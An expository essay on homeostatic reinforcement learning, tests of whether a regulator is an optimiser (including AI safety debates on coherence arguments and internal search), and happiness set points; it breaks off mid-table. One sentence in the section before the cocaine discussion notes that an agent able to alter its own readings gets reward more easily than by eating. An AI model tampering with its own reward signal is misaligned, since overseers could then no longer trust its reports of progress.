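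*Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* (Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita, 2022) applied the idea to salt. It simulated an experiment in which mice that were short of sodium drank about as much salty water as usual after salt was infused into their stomachs, but less if they had a strong salty taste in their mouths throughout the test. The simulated mice behaved the same way. They drank less with the constant taste because doing nothing also seemed to bring in salt, which reduced the advantage of drinking.

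In this version of the model, the agent estimates a food's effect from its taste and corrects the estimate when the actual effect is larger or smaller. Such an agent should gradually learn that saccharin supplies no energy, yet hungry rats were still running for it after 250 trials. A fixed, innate estimate would explain the saccharin result but not how rats come to prefer a new flavour tasted along with nutrients. An innate estimate that changes very slowly might explain both, though somebody would have to show that the same rate of change fits both experiments.

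Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, used the model to link behaviour to dopamine signals. They first adjusted it to match rats short of sodium, which took only about a tenth of their drink from a potassium solution when sodium was also available. Then they looked at the simulated rats' *prediction errors*, the differences between the rewards they received and those they expected. The errors for sodium were large when the simulated rats lacked it and shrank as the shortage eased, as dopamine signals do in real rats.

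This is a better test than fitting the drinking alone, because Duriez and colleagues hadn't adjusted the model to the dopamine recordings. They also report that the simulated rats liked lithium as much as sodium, as real rats do, but this is less impressive because they had assumed that the two salts taste the same to a rat that hasn't tried them.

Reward and stability are equivalent only if these estimates are right on average. An agent that can change its own readings can get reward more easily by doing that than by eating.

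### Cocaine and a set point that rises

*Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) uses a moving set point to explain why rats with six hours of access to cocaine take more and more of it. The simulated rat has one internal variable, probably related to the effects of dopamine. Cocaine raises this variable quickly, and it falls as the drug wears off. Each infusion also raises the set point a little, and time without cocaine lowers it again.

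With one hour of access a day, the set point has 23 hours to recover and stays where it was. With six hours it doesn't recover fully, so it is higher each day. The rat then needs more infusions to stay near the set point, because the body removes cocaine faster when there is more of it. In the simulation, the rise during access and the recovery afterwards cancel out at three hours a day, so a rat that had already escalated would stay at its high rate and a new rat wouldn't escalate.

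Keramati and colleagues tested a prediction that distinguishes their agent from a simpler regulator. Suppose a dose raises the variable by 10. An agent that minimises its squared error waits until the variable is 5 below the set point, because an earlier dose would leave it further from the set point than before. If the experimenter then secretly cuts the dose to 1.25, the agent still waits until the variable is 5 below, finds that the dose barely helps, and takes about four in quick succession before settling into a steady rate. A regulator that responds as soon as the variable falls below the set point has no shortfall to make up, so it goes straight to the new steady rate.

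Twenty-one rats received doses of 1 mg in the first hour and 0.125 mg in the second. After the dose dropped, the rats' first two gaps between infusions were shorter than their later ones, as the theory predicts. This is evidence against the simple threshold, but weaker evidence that the rats were minimising a squared error, because an animal might also press faster for a while whenever a reward is smaller than it expected.

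Their other test used existing data from 17 rats. Rats that started taking cocaine at lower doses also tended to reach higher maximum rates. One would expect this if some rats had higher set points than others, but one might also expect it if some found cocaine more rewarding for any other reason.

The model's most awkward assumption is that a rat must have a deficit before it first tries cocaine. Without one, the drug would only push the variable above its set point. Yet most laboratory rats learn to take cocaine if the dose is high enough. Keramati and colleagues suggest that life in a bare cage leaves rats short of stimulation, and they cite the "Rat Park" experiment, in which rats in a large, interesting colony drank much less morphine than rats living alone. This is plausible, but they accept that nobody can yet measure the deficit except by how much drug the rat takes, which is the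 behaviour the deficit is supposed to explain.

### From Ashby's Homeostat to the chance of survival

So far the drive function has been fitted to behaviour. One can also derive it from the chance of dying, an approach that goes back to Ashby's Homeostat.

Each of the machine's four units had a pointer that was supposed to stay near the centre. If a pointer went too far, a switch moved to another of its 25 positions and changed how the unit responded to the others. The machine kept switching until all the pointers were steady. It kept the first combination that worked, without comparing combinations to find the best one. There were 390,625 combinations, and each extra unit would have multiplied that number by 25, so a random search would soon have taken too long.

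In *Homeostatic agent for general environment* (2017), Naoto Yoshida replaced the random search with reinforcement learning. He also gave the agent something to maximise, which is the probability that it survives over many steps. This sounds quite different from staying near a set point, but a logarithm connects the two. Suppose that an animal's chance of surviving an hour with drive D is

e^(−D/1000)

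The chance of surviving several hours is the product of the hourly chances, which depends only on the sum of the drives. In the earlier table, the drives after the start total 100 for the animal that eats at once, 500 for the one that waits and 1,000 for the one that starves first, so their chances of survival are 90%, 61% and 37%. Maximising the chance of survival is therefore the same as minimising the sum of the drives, without any discounting.

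On this account the set point is the state in which the animal is least likely to die, and it needn't be stored as a value anywhere. The drive measures how dangerous the other states are. This makes the theory easier to test, because biologists can estimate the danger of cold or thirst without watching what the animal chooses. If the drive they calculate from death rates differed greatly from the one that fits the animal's choices, the animal couldn't be maximising survival. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that survival matters to evolution mainly as a means of reproduction, and that parents sometimes sacrifice themselves.

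The theory is harder to extend to things the body doesn't regulate. In 2011 Keramati and Gutkin warned against applying it carelessly to money, companionship or novelty. The 2025 review is more hopeful, and discusses the idea that people set themselves financial goals that work like set points. But a person who reaches a savings target can choose a higher one, so here too researchers would have to name the target in advance.

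### Set points as expectations

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of *active inference* explains behaviour without using reward. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. When the input differs from the prediction, the brain can either change the prediction or act to make it come true. A set point is then a kind of prediction. For example, the brain predicts a body temperature of 37°C and makes the body shiver when it is colder than that.

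The theory measures the mismatch as *surprise*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of finding such an animal in that state. Keramati and Gutkin propose that surprise and drive are the same quantity:

probability of a state ∝ e^(−drive)

If that is right, minimising surprise and minimising drive lead to the same behaviour, at least for an agent that knows its own state and the consequences of its actions. Keramati and Gutkin still say the two kinds of agent work differently, because theirs can stay stable only by calculating rewards and learning from them, while an active inference agent reduces surprise directly. This is their account of a rival theory, and supporters of active inference might describe the difference in other terms.

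Active inference and homeostatic reinforcement learning can make different predictions when the agent is uncertain. In common versions of active inference, an agent values information for its own sake as well as for its usefulness. Suppose a rat that is neither hungry nor thirsty can look behind a screen, and nothing behind the screen could ever affect its body. Active inference predicts that the rat may look. Under basic homeostatic reinforcement learning it has no reason to, and Keramati and Gutkin list the reward of novelty among the things their theory doesn't explain. Animals clearly do explore, which favours active inference here, although Yoshida and colleagues point out that one can add a separate reward for exploration to a homeostatic agent.

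The two theories also make different predictions if an animal learns its expectations from its own life. Under active inference, an animal that has been cold for months should then come to expect the cold and defend a lower temperature, whereas an agent with a fixed set point would keep trying to get warm. Supporters of active inference can answer that evolution fixes the expectations that matter for survival, so no amount of cold makes an animal expect to be at 30°C. In that case the two theories again predict the same behaviour, and an experimenter would have to look at how the animal handles uncertainty to choose between them.

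## Tests of whether a regulator is an optimiser

An agent that learns to minimise its drive and a loop that only reacts to errors can both hold a temperature steady. People who ask whether either is "really" an optimiser may mean several things. They may be asking whether somebody could describe the behaviour as maximising something, whether the system keeps returning to a small set of states, whether it searches through options internally, or whether assuming a goal helps to predict it. The same system can pass some of these tests and fail others, as four examples show:

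- A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom and stays there.
- A thermostat changes a room's heating in proportion to the room's deviation from 20°C.
- A controller with forecasts does the same, but it also records how much heat the house lost at each hour of recent days and supplies that heat in advance.
- A planner has a model of the house. It simulates many heating schedules for the next twelve hours, calculates the expected squared deviation from 20°C for each, and carries out the best one.

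### Kalman's inverse problem

It is easy to say the marble minimises its height. A case where a similar description fails helps show whether such descriptions have any content.

An engineer usually starts with a cost function, such as a penalty for being too cold plus a penalty for using fuel, and looks for the control rule that minimises it. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked the reverse question of whether every rule that keeps a system stable minimises some sensible cost function. Karafyllis, Vokos and Krstic (2024) recount in *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* that his answer was no.

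Take a chemical reactor in which the reaction gives off heat and runs faster when it is warm. If the reactor is slightly too warm, it gets warmer still, and if it is slightly too cool, it gets cooler. Let x be the deviation from the target temperature and u the heating or cooling that the controller adds. A simple model of the reactor is

x' = x + u

where x' is the rate at which the deviation changes. Suppose the controller follows the proportional rule u = −kx, where k is the gain. The deviation then changes at the rate (1 − k)x, so it shrinks if k is more than 1.

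Suppose also that the cost is the total over time of qx² + u², where q says how much deviations matter compared with effort. For this reactor, a gain k is the best one if

q = k² − 2k

A gain of 3 gives q = 3, so it minimises the cost 3x² + u². A gain of 1.5 also keeps the reactor stable, but it gives q = −0.75, which would reward deviations from the target. No cost of the form qx² + u² makes a gain of 1.5 the best choice unless q is negative.

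| Gain | Total squared deviation | Total squared effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

A controller with a gain of 2 does better than one with a gain of 1.5 on both deviation and effort, because the weaker controller lets the deviation last so long that it uses more effort overall.

A house is easier to control because its temperature drifts back towards its usual level on its own. If x' = −x + u, the condition becomes q = k² + 2k, which is positive for every positive gain. The thermostat is optimal for some ordinary cost function, whichever positive gain its designer chose.

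Even the reactor controller's gain of 1.5 is optimal if we allow stranger cost functions. The cost (u + 1.5x)² is zero when the controller follows its rule and positive otherwise. A similar cost function makes any gain optimal, including 0.5, which would let the reactor overheat.

Kreindler and Jameson (1972) proved a general version of this in *Optimality of linear control systems*. Every linear system whose feedback depends only on its present state is optimal for some quadratic cost that includes a product of state and control. Here that product is the 3xu term in the expansion of (u + 1.5x)². If the cost can also depend on how quickly the control changes, the result extends to smooth linear controllers with memory and feedforward. These would include a linear version of the controller with forecasts.

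The description test is therefore empty unless we restrict the costs. For example, *Inverse Optimal Feedback and Gain Margins for Unicycle Stabilization* (2025), a paper on steering a wheeled vehicle, restricts meaningful costs to those that are zero when the state and the control are both zero, and positive otherwise. The cost (u + 1.5x)² does not qualify, because it is also zero when a reactor is one degree too warm and receives 1.5 units of cooling.

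With this restriction, passing the test does imply something about a controller's behaviour. In the reactor, only gains above 2 are optimal for an ordinary cost in x² and u², and a controller with such a gain keeps the reactor stable even if a fault halves the controller's power. The same fault reduces a gain of 1.5 to 0.75, and the reactor overheats. Karafyllis and colleagues prove similar safety margins for a controller that moves a container of sloshing liquid.

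But passing the test does not show what is inside the controller. Karafyllis and colleagues explain that finding the best rule for a given cost function is practically impossible for nonlinear systems with more than a few variables. Engineers can instead construct a stabilising rule and then prove that it minimises some meaningful cost function. The finished controller can apply the rule without ever calculating that function.

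### Coherence arguments

Researchers have had much the same argument about whether advanced AI systems must pursue goals. That argument starts from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Levine (2026) states in *Math for AI Safety*. Suppose an agent can compare any two gambles, its preferences never form a cycle, small changes in probability never abruptly reverse those preferences, and mixing two gambles in the same proportion with a third doesn't change which it prefers. Then there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the gambles exactly as the agent does.

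An agent that violates these conditions can spend money and gain nothing. In one example, a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco, which leaves her where she started and $150 poorer. *Coherence arguments* hold that a sufficiently capable agent would avoid such losses and therefore act like a utility maximiser. People often conclude that it would also pursue goals.

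Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that the last step doesn't follow. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarises his reason, which is that whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks that exact history above every other. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that ranks twitching highest. Both this utility function and the cost (u + 1.5x)² score the agent on whether it does what it does anyway.

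In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo considered whether restricting what utility can depend on would help. If utility can depend on the whole history of the world, the traveller may just like round trips. If it can depend only on the state of the world at each moment, her trip looks like a mistake, but the restriction also rules out some reasonable aims. Suppose a writer wants somebody to read her book every year for the next thousand years. There may be no moment at which the state of the world shows whether this happened.

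Ngo also points out that the traveller never returns to exactly the same state, because she is older and remembers the journey. So even the restricted version excludes no behaviour until an observer decides which differences matter. Ngo later added that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the broad argument.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound, but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) defends the weaker claim that coherence pushes agents towards pursuing goals. Levine describes two ways this could happen. Agents that pay for a series of trades that returns them to where they started end up poorer, so competition may favour agents that look like maximisers.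 Developers also train AI agents with reinforcement learning, which scores their actions with an explicit reward.

These replies are plausible, but they rely on facts about competition and training that aren't in the theorem. If developers reward an agent for what it achieves, going round in circles will score badly, and training will tend to remove it. The developers' choice of reward then plays the same role as the engineer's requirement that the cost function be in x² and u².

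### Returning to a small set of states

In 2020 Alex Flint proposed a definition of optimisation that doesn't mention utility. He defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states to a much smaller set of target states, and continues to do so if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both the thing that changes and whatever changes it, so there is no need to identify a separate optimiser inside it.

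A program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving a guess fits this definition. If somebody changes the guess halfway through, the program still ends up at about 1.414. A satellite without thrusters doesn't fit if the target is its original orbit, because a push leaves it in a different one.

All four example systems fit the definition, but they cope with different disturbances. The marble recovers from a push, but comes to rest somewhere else if somebody tilts the bowl. The thermostat copes with a lasting draught, though it settles a little below 20°C. The controller with forecasts can remove most of this gap once it has learned the new heat loss. If somebody tells the planner that the heater will be off tomorrow morning, it can warm the house beforehand.

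It is not obvious how small the target set has to be, because the reduction in possible states depends on what the observer's description includes. Suppose a room can start anywhere between 5°C and 35°C and always ends within half a degree of 20°C. The temperature range shrinks by a factor of 30. If the description also includes ten indicator lights that can each start on or off but always end off, the number of possible states shrinks by a further factor of 1,024, although the heating works no better.

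Critics have found other awkward cases for the definition. A capped bottle of water isn't an optimising system if the starting states and the target states are both "water in the bottle". But in a sealed room, a bottle whose cap let water molecules in and not out would gradually collect the water vapour in the air. It would fit the definition, though few people would call the cap an optimiser.

The definition also excludes some systems that seem to belong. A very capable machine might keep a chess set in a particular position but stop trying as soon as anybody moves a piece. Its starting and target states are the same, so it doesn't qualify, even if it would work very hard to protect the board. An agent that tries to travel as fast as possible doesn't qualify either, because it would always prefer to go faster and so has no target set.

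Flint's definition therefore fits a thermostat better than an agent that maximises an unbounded quantity. Some critics suggest replacing the target set with a ranking of all states, so that a system optimises if it moves up the ranking despite disturbances. This would count the fast traveller as an optimiser, but it again raises the question of which rankings to allow.

*Defining optimization*, a research page on the theory of agents, says that there is still no accepted formal definition of an optimising system. It counts a system as an optimiser if it settles into a stable set of states, and reserves "agent" for the more interesting cases. This is consistent, and close to Ashby's view that a pendulum is goal-seeking. But it makes even a marble an optimiser, so the label tells us very little about a system.

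### Search inside the system

Abram Demski distinguishes two ways a system can reach its target, *selection* and *control*. In selection, the system can examine many candidates and keep the best, as a chess program does when it compares possible moves. In control, the system has only one real sequence of events, and each action changes the situation it has to continue from. A guided missile, for example, can't return to the launcher to try another route. The thermostat only controls, whereas the planner selects among simulated schedules to control the real temperature.

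In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective the system itself represents. The planner clearly meets this definition. The marble doesn't, because it represents nothing, and neither does the thermostat, because it calculates a single response without comparing it to any other. The simulated animal described earlier, whose needs for warmth and water compete, also fails, because it calculates errors but doesn't compare courses of action.

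The controller with forecasts is a less clear case. It calculates its heating from a formula, but if it adjusts its forecast whenever the forecast is wrong, one could describe the learning as a search for accurate forecasts rather than good heating schedules, with small prediction error as its objective. So a controller could contain an optimiser that isn't optimising the temperature.

The definition can also distinguish between two systems that behave the same way. Suppose an engineer runs the planner for every combination of indoor temperature, weather and time of day, and stores the answers in a table. A controller that looks up the answers heats the house exactly as the planner would, but it doesn't search. If the owner then installs better windows and updates the planner's model, the planner changes its schedules, while the table still gives the old answers.

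However, a system can adapt in this way without searching. Suppose the reactor's controller stores the weight q and calculates its gain from

k = 1 + √(1 + q)

which is the earlier condition solved for k. If the owner raises q from 3 to 8, the gain rises from 3 to 4. The controller considers no alternatives, but it adapts to the new objective just as well as a controller that searched through every possible gain. We could call the calculation a very short search, but then it is hard to say what the word excludes.

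For prediction, it seems to matter whether the system works out its action from an objective and a model, but not whether it does so by search or algebra. The equivalence between reward and deviation in homeostatic reinforcement learning specifies which behaviour is best, but not how an agent finds it. A trained agent may act on stored values without ever comparing future plans.

### When assuming a goal improves predictions

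The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that a description in terms of goals should be judged by how well it predicts. To take the *intentional stance* towards a system is to assume that it has beliefs and desires, and to predict that it will do what would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. Levine thinks this stance is increasingly useful for AI agents. For example, when an agent books the wrong flight, even the person running it asks what it was trying to do.

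Several researchers have proposed numerical measures of whether a system pursues a goal. In 2018 Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed comparing the explanation that a system is an agent pursuing a goal with the explanation that it is a "device" that turns inputs into outputs by some rule. In 2024 Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed measuring how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random.

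The choice of comparison can decide the verdict on the thermostat. Suppose an observer spends ten hours predicting whether it will turn the heating up or down. Random guessing gives each actual choice a probability of 0.5. Assuming that the thermostat wants the room at 20°C gives each a probability of 0.9. The gain per choice is

log₂(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.85 bits

or 8.5 bits over the ten hours. But the rule "up when the room is below 20°C, down when it is above" also gives each choice a probability of 0.9, so compared with this rule the gain is zero. The thermostat looks quite goal-directed next to random behaviour and not at all goal-directed next to a simple device.

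These measures also depend on which goals the observer considers. As in Kalman's problem, the observer can predict a system's behaviour perfectly by assigning it the goal of doing exactly what it does.

A goal is most useful for predicting what a controller will do when conditions change. Suppose two controllers have been running the chemical reactor with a gain of 3. One has that gain built in, while the other calculates it from the cost 3x² + u² and a model of the reactor. We then move both to the house, where a gain of 1 minimises this cost.

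If the second controller has a correct model of the house, it will change its gain to 1. The first will keep its gain at 3, so its total penalty will be 50% higher than the second's. An observer can still describe the first controller as optimal, but only by increasing the deviation weight from 3 to 15. An observer who has to rewrite the goal after every move can't use it to predict what the controller will do.

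Levine proposes a harder test, in which somebody connects the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets too cold, the thermostat turns up the output, which makes the room colder still. The controller with forecasts does the same, and so does the planner if its model still predicts that more output means more heat. The planner can recover only if it can correct its model, so internal search is not enough to keep a system on target in new conditions.

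A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt connects success and models more precisely. As Levine describes it, an observer knows an agent's utility function and changes the agent's environment in many ways, telling it each time what has changed. If the agent always does nearly as well as possible, the observer can derive from its choices an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that affect its utility. The better the agent does, the more accurate this model is. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision affects its utility directly, without altering the environmental variables that its utility depends on. This excludes most regulation, because regulators usually work by changing those variables, as a heater changes the temperature of a room.

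The observer extracts the model by finding the points at which the agent switches from one action to another. In Levine's example, an agent chooses between two treatments, and which one works depends on whether the patient has a hidden condition. Suppose treatment A cures 90% of people who have the condition, treatment B cures 60% of people who don't, and neither helps anybody else. The best policy switches from B to A when the share of patients with the condition passes 40%, because at that point both treatments cure the same share of patients (0.9 × 0.4 = 0.6 × 0.6). An observer who sees the agent switch at 40% can infer that it acts as if A were 1.5 times as effective as B.

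In 2025 Richens, Everitt and David Abel extended the idea to agents that pursue goals with many steps. If an agent can handle a large enough range of such goals, an observer can estimate from its policy how likely each action is to lead to each new state. The possible error shrinks with the square root of the number of sub-goals in a sequence, so it halves when the sequences are four times as long. This result is of little use for a thermostat, which has one goal and reaches it only under familiar conditions.

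Neither result shows that a goal can be inferred from behaviour alone. Suppose the planner holds the room at 17°C. Its target might be 17°C, or its target might be 20°C and its model might wrongly treat the thermometer as reading three degrees too low. As Levine notes, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairs of goals and models. An engineer who could correct the planner's model could tell which target it had by watching whether the temperature rose.

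### Whether a good regulator must contain a model

People often cite two older theorems as proof that successful regulators must represent the world. One is the *good regulator theorem*, which Roger Conant and Ashby published in 1970. Their proof supports a weaker claim than the paper's title, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, the outcome depends on the state of the system and the regulator's response. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimises the outcome's entropy. They showed that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state. Suppose a heater keeps a room at one temperature by running at low power in mild weather, medium power in cool weather and high power in cold weather. Conant and Ashby call such a list of responses a "model".

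The theorem assumes that the regulator's response can depend on the full state of the system, and it doesn't require the regulator to predict anything. Under its definition, a room that is always at 5°C is as well regulated as one always at 20°C, because both outcomes are perfectly predictable. A thermostat can satisfy the theorem without representing anything beyond the current temperature.

In 2021 John Wentworth published a version of the good regulator theorem with a stronger conclusion. His regulator receives partial information about the system, stores what it needs, and is later given one of many possible tasks. If the tasks are varied enough, the best regulator with the smallest memory has to store the probabilities of the system's possible states. This is much closer to the ordinary meaning of "model", but the result depends on the variety of tasks, because a regulator with only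 one task can discard most of that information.

In 2025, Nathaniel Virgo and colleagues showed that if an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as new information arrives. This result applies to many more systems than the original theorem. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they belong to the observer's interpretation, so it doesn't establish whether the agent has an internal model in any stronger sense.

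The *internal model principle*, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in the 1970s, is more informative about the regulator's mechanism. Suppose a controller uses feedback to remove the error completely for a class of disturbances, such as all constant losses, and still does so if the system's properties change slightly. Then the controller must contain a copy of the process that generates those disturbances.

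In the earlier numerical example, the integral controller's running total stays constant when the error is zero, so it can keep replacing a constant loss. The proportional controller has no part that can do this. To cancel a loss that rises and falls every day, a linear controller would need a part that oscillates every 24 hours by itself.

A controller with a fixed forecast can also remove the error, but only for one size of loss, so it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

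The brain clock that makes mice drink before they sleep looks like the oscillator the principle would require. But the theorem can't prove that a mouse needs a clock, because bodies aren't linear and rarely remove errors completely. The evidence that mice need one comes from the experiments that blocked the clock's signal.

Manuel Baltieri and colleagues (2025) showed that an internal model in the control engineer's sense can be seen as a special case of a kind of Bayesian reasoning that tracks which states are possible rather than how probable they are. On this view, even a running total has very basic beliefs. But having a model doesn't make a system an optimiser on Hubinger's definition, because the running total is not an objective and the controller doesn't use it to compare actions.

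### Where the verdicts differ

| System | Can be described as maximising something | Returns to a small set of states | Searches for good actions | A goal predicts it better than a simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Controller with forecasts | Yes | Yes | No, though it may search for good forecasts | Slightly, when the usual heat loss changes |
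| Planner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, when its model covers the new conditions |

The disagreement about the marble is only about words. Flint's definition includes it and Hubinger's excludes it, but supporters of either would make the same predictions about where it will roll. The same is true of the thermostat, as long as everybody knows how it works.

If nobody knows how a system works, calling it an optimiser may be a claim about what it will do next. An observer who has watched only the heating can't tell whether a planner or a table of stored answers controls it. An observer who believes it is a planner should expect the schedule to change when the owner enters a new target or updates the planner's model, while one who believes it is a table should expect the schedule to stay the same. The owner can test these predictions in an afternoon.

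Experimenters can test animals in a similar way. Berridge's salt-depleted rats approached the lever, although a stored habit would have made them keep avoiding it. This doesn't show that they compared alternative plans, because the smell of food can attract a hungry person without any planning.

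## Whether happiness is held near a set point

Berridge's rats were correcting a shortage of salt, which an experimenter can measure. Some psychologists think happiness also has a set point, to which people return after good and bad events. If so, a person who tries to maximise her happiness is working against her own regulation. Researchers test the idea using *subjective well-being*, people's own reports of their mood and satisfaction with life.

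### From the treadmill to homeostasis

Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell described the *hedonic treadmill* in 1971. On this view, events change people's happiness for a while, but people soon adapt and feel neutral again, so pursuing happiness brings no lasting gain.

David Lykken and Auke Tellegen argued in 1996 that each person has their own, largely inherited set point. They measured the well-being of twins at about the age of 20 and again ten years later, as Cummins, Li and colleagues (2013) recount in *A demonstration of set-points for subjective wellbeing*. People's first and second scores correlated at 0.50. One twin's first score correlated with the other twin's second score at 0.40 for identical twins and 0.07 for non-identical twins. Since 0.40 is 80% of 0.50, Lykken and Tellegen concluded that genes largely determine the stable part of happiness. They suggested that trying to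 be happier may be "as futile as trying to be taller".

This conclusion doesn't follow. A correlation depends on how people compare with each other, so if everybody became ten points happier, these correlations would stay the same. Height is strongly inherited too, yet whole populations have grown taller as children ate better. The stable part also accounts for only about half of the variation in a single score, so on these figures inherited differences account for about 40% of that variation.

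Robert Cummins, an Australian psychologist, developed the set point idea into a theory of regulation. The regulated variable is a background mood, mostly contentment, whose normal level depends on a person's genes. Getting used to changes helps protect this mood, as do self-esteem, optimism and a sense of control. For example, an optimistic student who fails an exam may tell herself she will pass next time.

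If a problem is too severe or lasts too long, the buffers fail and the problem determines the person's mood. On this theory, depression is a failure of regulation, much like hypothermia. When someone falls into icy water, their body gets colder, but its set point is still 37°C.

### Lottery winners and accident victims

The best-known evidence for the treadmill comes from *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), in which Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman compared 22 major lottery winners, 22 controls who had not won and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were no happier than the controls and took less pleasure in everyday events. The accident victims were less happy than the controls, with an average rating of 2.96 against 3.82 on a scale from 0 to 5.

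The researchers interviewed people only after the event, so the study can't show that anybody returned to an earlier level. It was also very small. With 22 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference between winners and controls is about

1.96 × √(1/22 + 1/22) = 0.59 standard deviations

in each direction, so the study could easily have missed a substantial benefit. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Brickman et al. (1978)*, the winners had won at least $50,000, and 48% of the winners in the sample did not take part. If the unhappy winners were less willing to talk, the study overestimated how happy winners are.

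People often add that happiness returns to normal within a year. Cummins and colleagues trace this claim to a 1993 twin study that did not measure any life events. The papers it cited in support included one on depression after bereavement and another on elderly people in institutions.

### Ten years of answers from Australia

Cummins and colleagues looked for set points in a yearly survey of Australian households, in which people rated their satisfaction with their lives, all things considered, from 0 to 10. They used data from the 7,356 people who had answered ten years in a row, left out 74 who had answered 10 every time, and multiplied the ratings by ten to give a scale from 0 to 100.

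They reasoned that most of a person's answers lie near her set point, and that unusual answers come from times when regulation has failed. To remove the unusual answers, they grouped people by their average answer, mostly into categories five points wide, and discarded every answer more than two standard deviations from its category's mean. They then recalculated each person's average, regrouped the people and repeated the process until no answer fell outside the limits. This removed 12,013 of the 73,560 answers, or about 16%.

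Before trimming, the standard deviation of a typical person's answers fell fairly steadily, from 17.9 points in the lowest category to 5.3 in the highest. After trimming, it was almost constant, between 4.5 and 5.0, in the four categories from 71 to 90. Cummins and colleagues argue that successful regulation should keep people's answers within an equally narrow range wherever their set points are. They therefore conclude that set points lie between 71 and 90, each with a normal range 18 to 20 points wide.

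However, the trimming could produce this pattern without any set points. Because people answered in whole numbers, every score is a multiple of ten. The final limits left only scores of 70 and 80 in the two categories from 71 to 80, and only scores of 80 and 90 in the two categories from 81 to 90. If p is the share of a person's remaining scores that are the higher of the two, their standard deviation is

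10 × √(p × (1 − p))

When only two neighbouring scores remain, the spread is 4 if a fifth of the scores are the higher one and 5 if half are, so one should expect a typical spread of a little under 5. In the categories on either side, 66 to 70 and 91 to 95, three different scores remained and the spread was larger.

The procedure can also give a set point to someone who never returns to one. Suppose a woman answers 9 for three years, 8 for the next three and 7 for the last four. Her average is 79, and the first three rounds remove none of her answers. In the fourth round the limits for her category are 66.5 and 89.9, so her three 9s are removed. Her average drops to about 74, and she now appears to have a set point there and a narrow normal range, although her satisfaction only declined over the ten years.

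More generally, the procedure ignores the order of the answers. Cummins and colleagues would have found the same set points if they had shuffled each person's ten years of answers. A test of regulation needs that order, because regulation is a claim about what happens after a disturbance. The survey does show that most people are fairly satisfied in most years, but this could reflect a settling point rather than a set point, since most people also keep much the same health, marriage and job from one year to the next.

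### Events that leave a lasting mark

Other researchers have followed people through particular events. In 2004 Richard Lucas and his colleagues reported on more than 24,000 people in Germany over 15 years. People who lost their jobs became much less satisfied and then partly recovered, but on average they remained below their old level even after they found work again. In 2008 Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee estimated that people who became disabled regained about 30% to 50% of the well-being they had lost, depending on how severe the disability was.

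In a review also from 2008, Andrew Clark and colleagues agreed that long unemployment has a lasting effect, but found no event with a lasting *positive* effect on average. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini published a likely example in 2020. They surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw and compared large winners with similar players. This is a much better test than the 1978 study, because chance decides which of two similar players wins. The large winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect showed no sign of fading after more than a decade. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller.

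By then, Diener, Lucas and Scollon had proposed five revisions to the treadmill model in *Beyond the hedonic treadmill* (2006). They argued that most people's set points are not neutral, that set points differ between people, and that one person can have several, because pleasant emotions, unpleasant emotions and life satisfaction can move in different directions. They also argued that set points can change, and that people differ in whether they adapt to the same event.

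These revisions fit the evidence much better than the original model, but they leave little for the set point to explain. If a person has several set points and any of them can change, "set point" may just be another name for how happy she has usually been.

Cummins and colleagues instead keep the set point fixed and treat lasting unhappiness as failed regulation, so a change in satisfaction does not by itself refute their theory. The theory also predicts that extra money or support should help people whose regulation has failed much more than people already in their normal range.

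But the theory then rules out very little, because a small lasting change can fit inside a range 20 points wide and a large one counts as a failure of regulation. Shivering shows that a body is below its target temperature, but nobody has an equally clear sign for happiness.

### Happiness as a measuring instrument

Happiness could return to a baseline even if nothing regulates it. In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, the economists Rayo and Becker (2005) treat happiness as an instrument for comparing options, like a voltmeter that gives the best reading when set to the right range.

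Their example is a hunter-gatherer looking for fruit. She knows things that her genes can't specify, such as which trees are ripe this week. Natural selection therefore favours happiness that depends on how much fruit she finds, while she chooses where to look. The amount she finds is the average for the place she chooses plus some luck. She goes where her expected happiness is highest.

The model limits her in two ways. Her happiness has a minimum and a maximum, here 0 and 1, because a brain can produce only so much reward. She also can't tell two options apart if their expected happiness differs too little. Suppose the smallest difference she can notice is 0.05, and luck varies the yield of a place with a standard deviation of 2 pieces of fruit. In an ordinary season, the better of two places yields 10 pieces on average and the other yields 9. In a rich season, they yield 60 and 59.

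| Season | How happiness depends on fruit | Expected happiness, better place | Expected happiness, other place | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Rises evenly from 0 to 1 between 0 and 100 pieces | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
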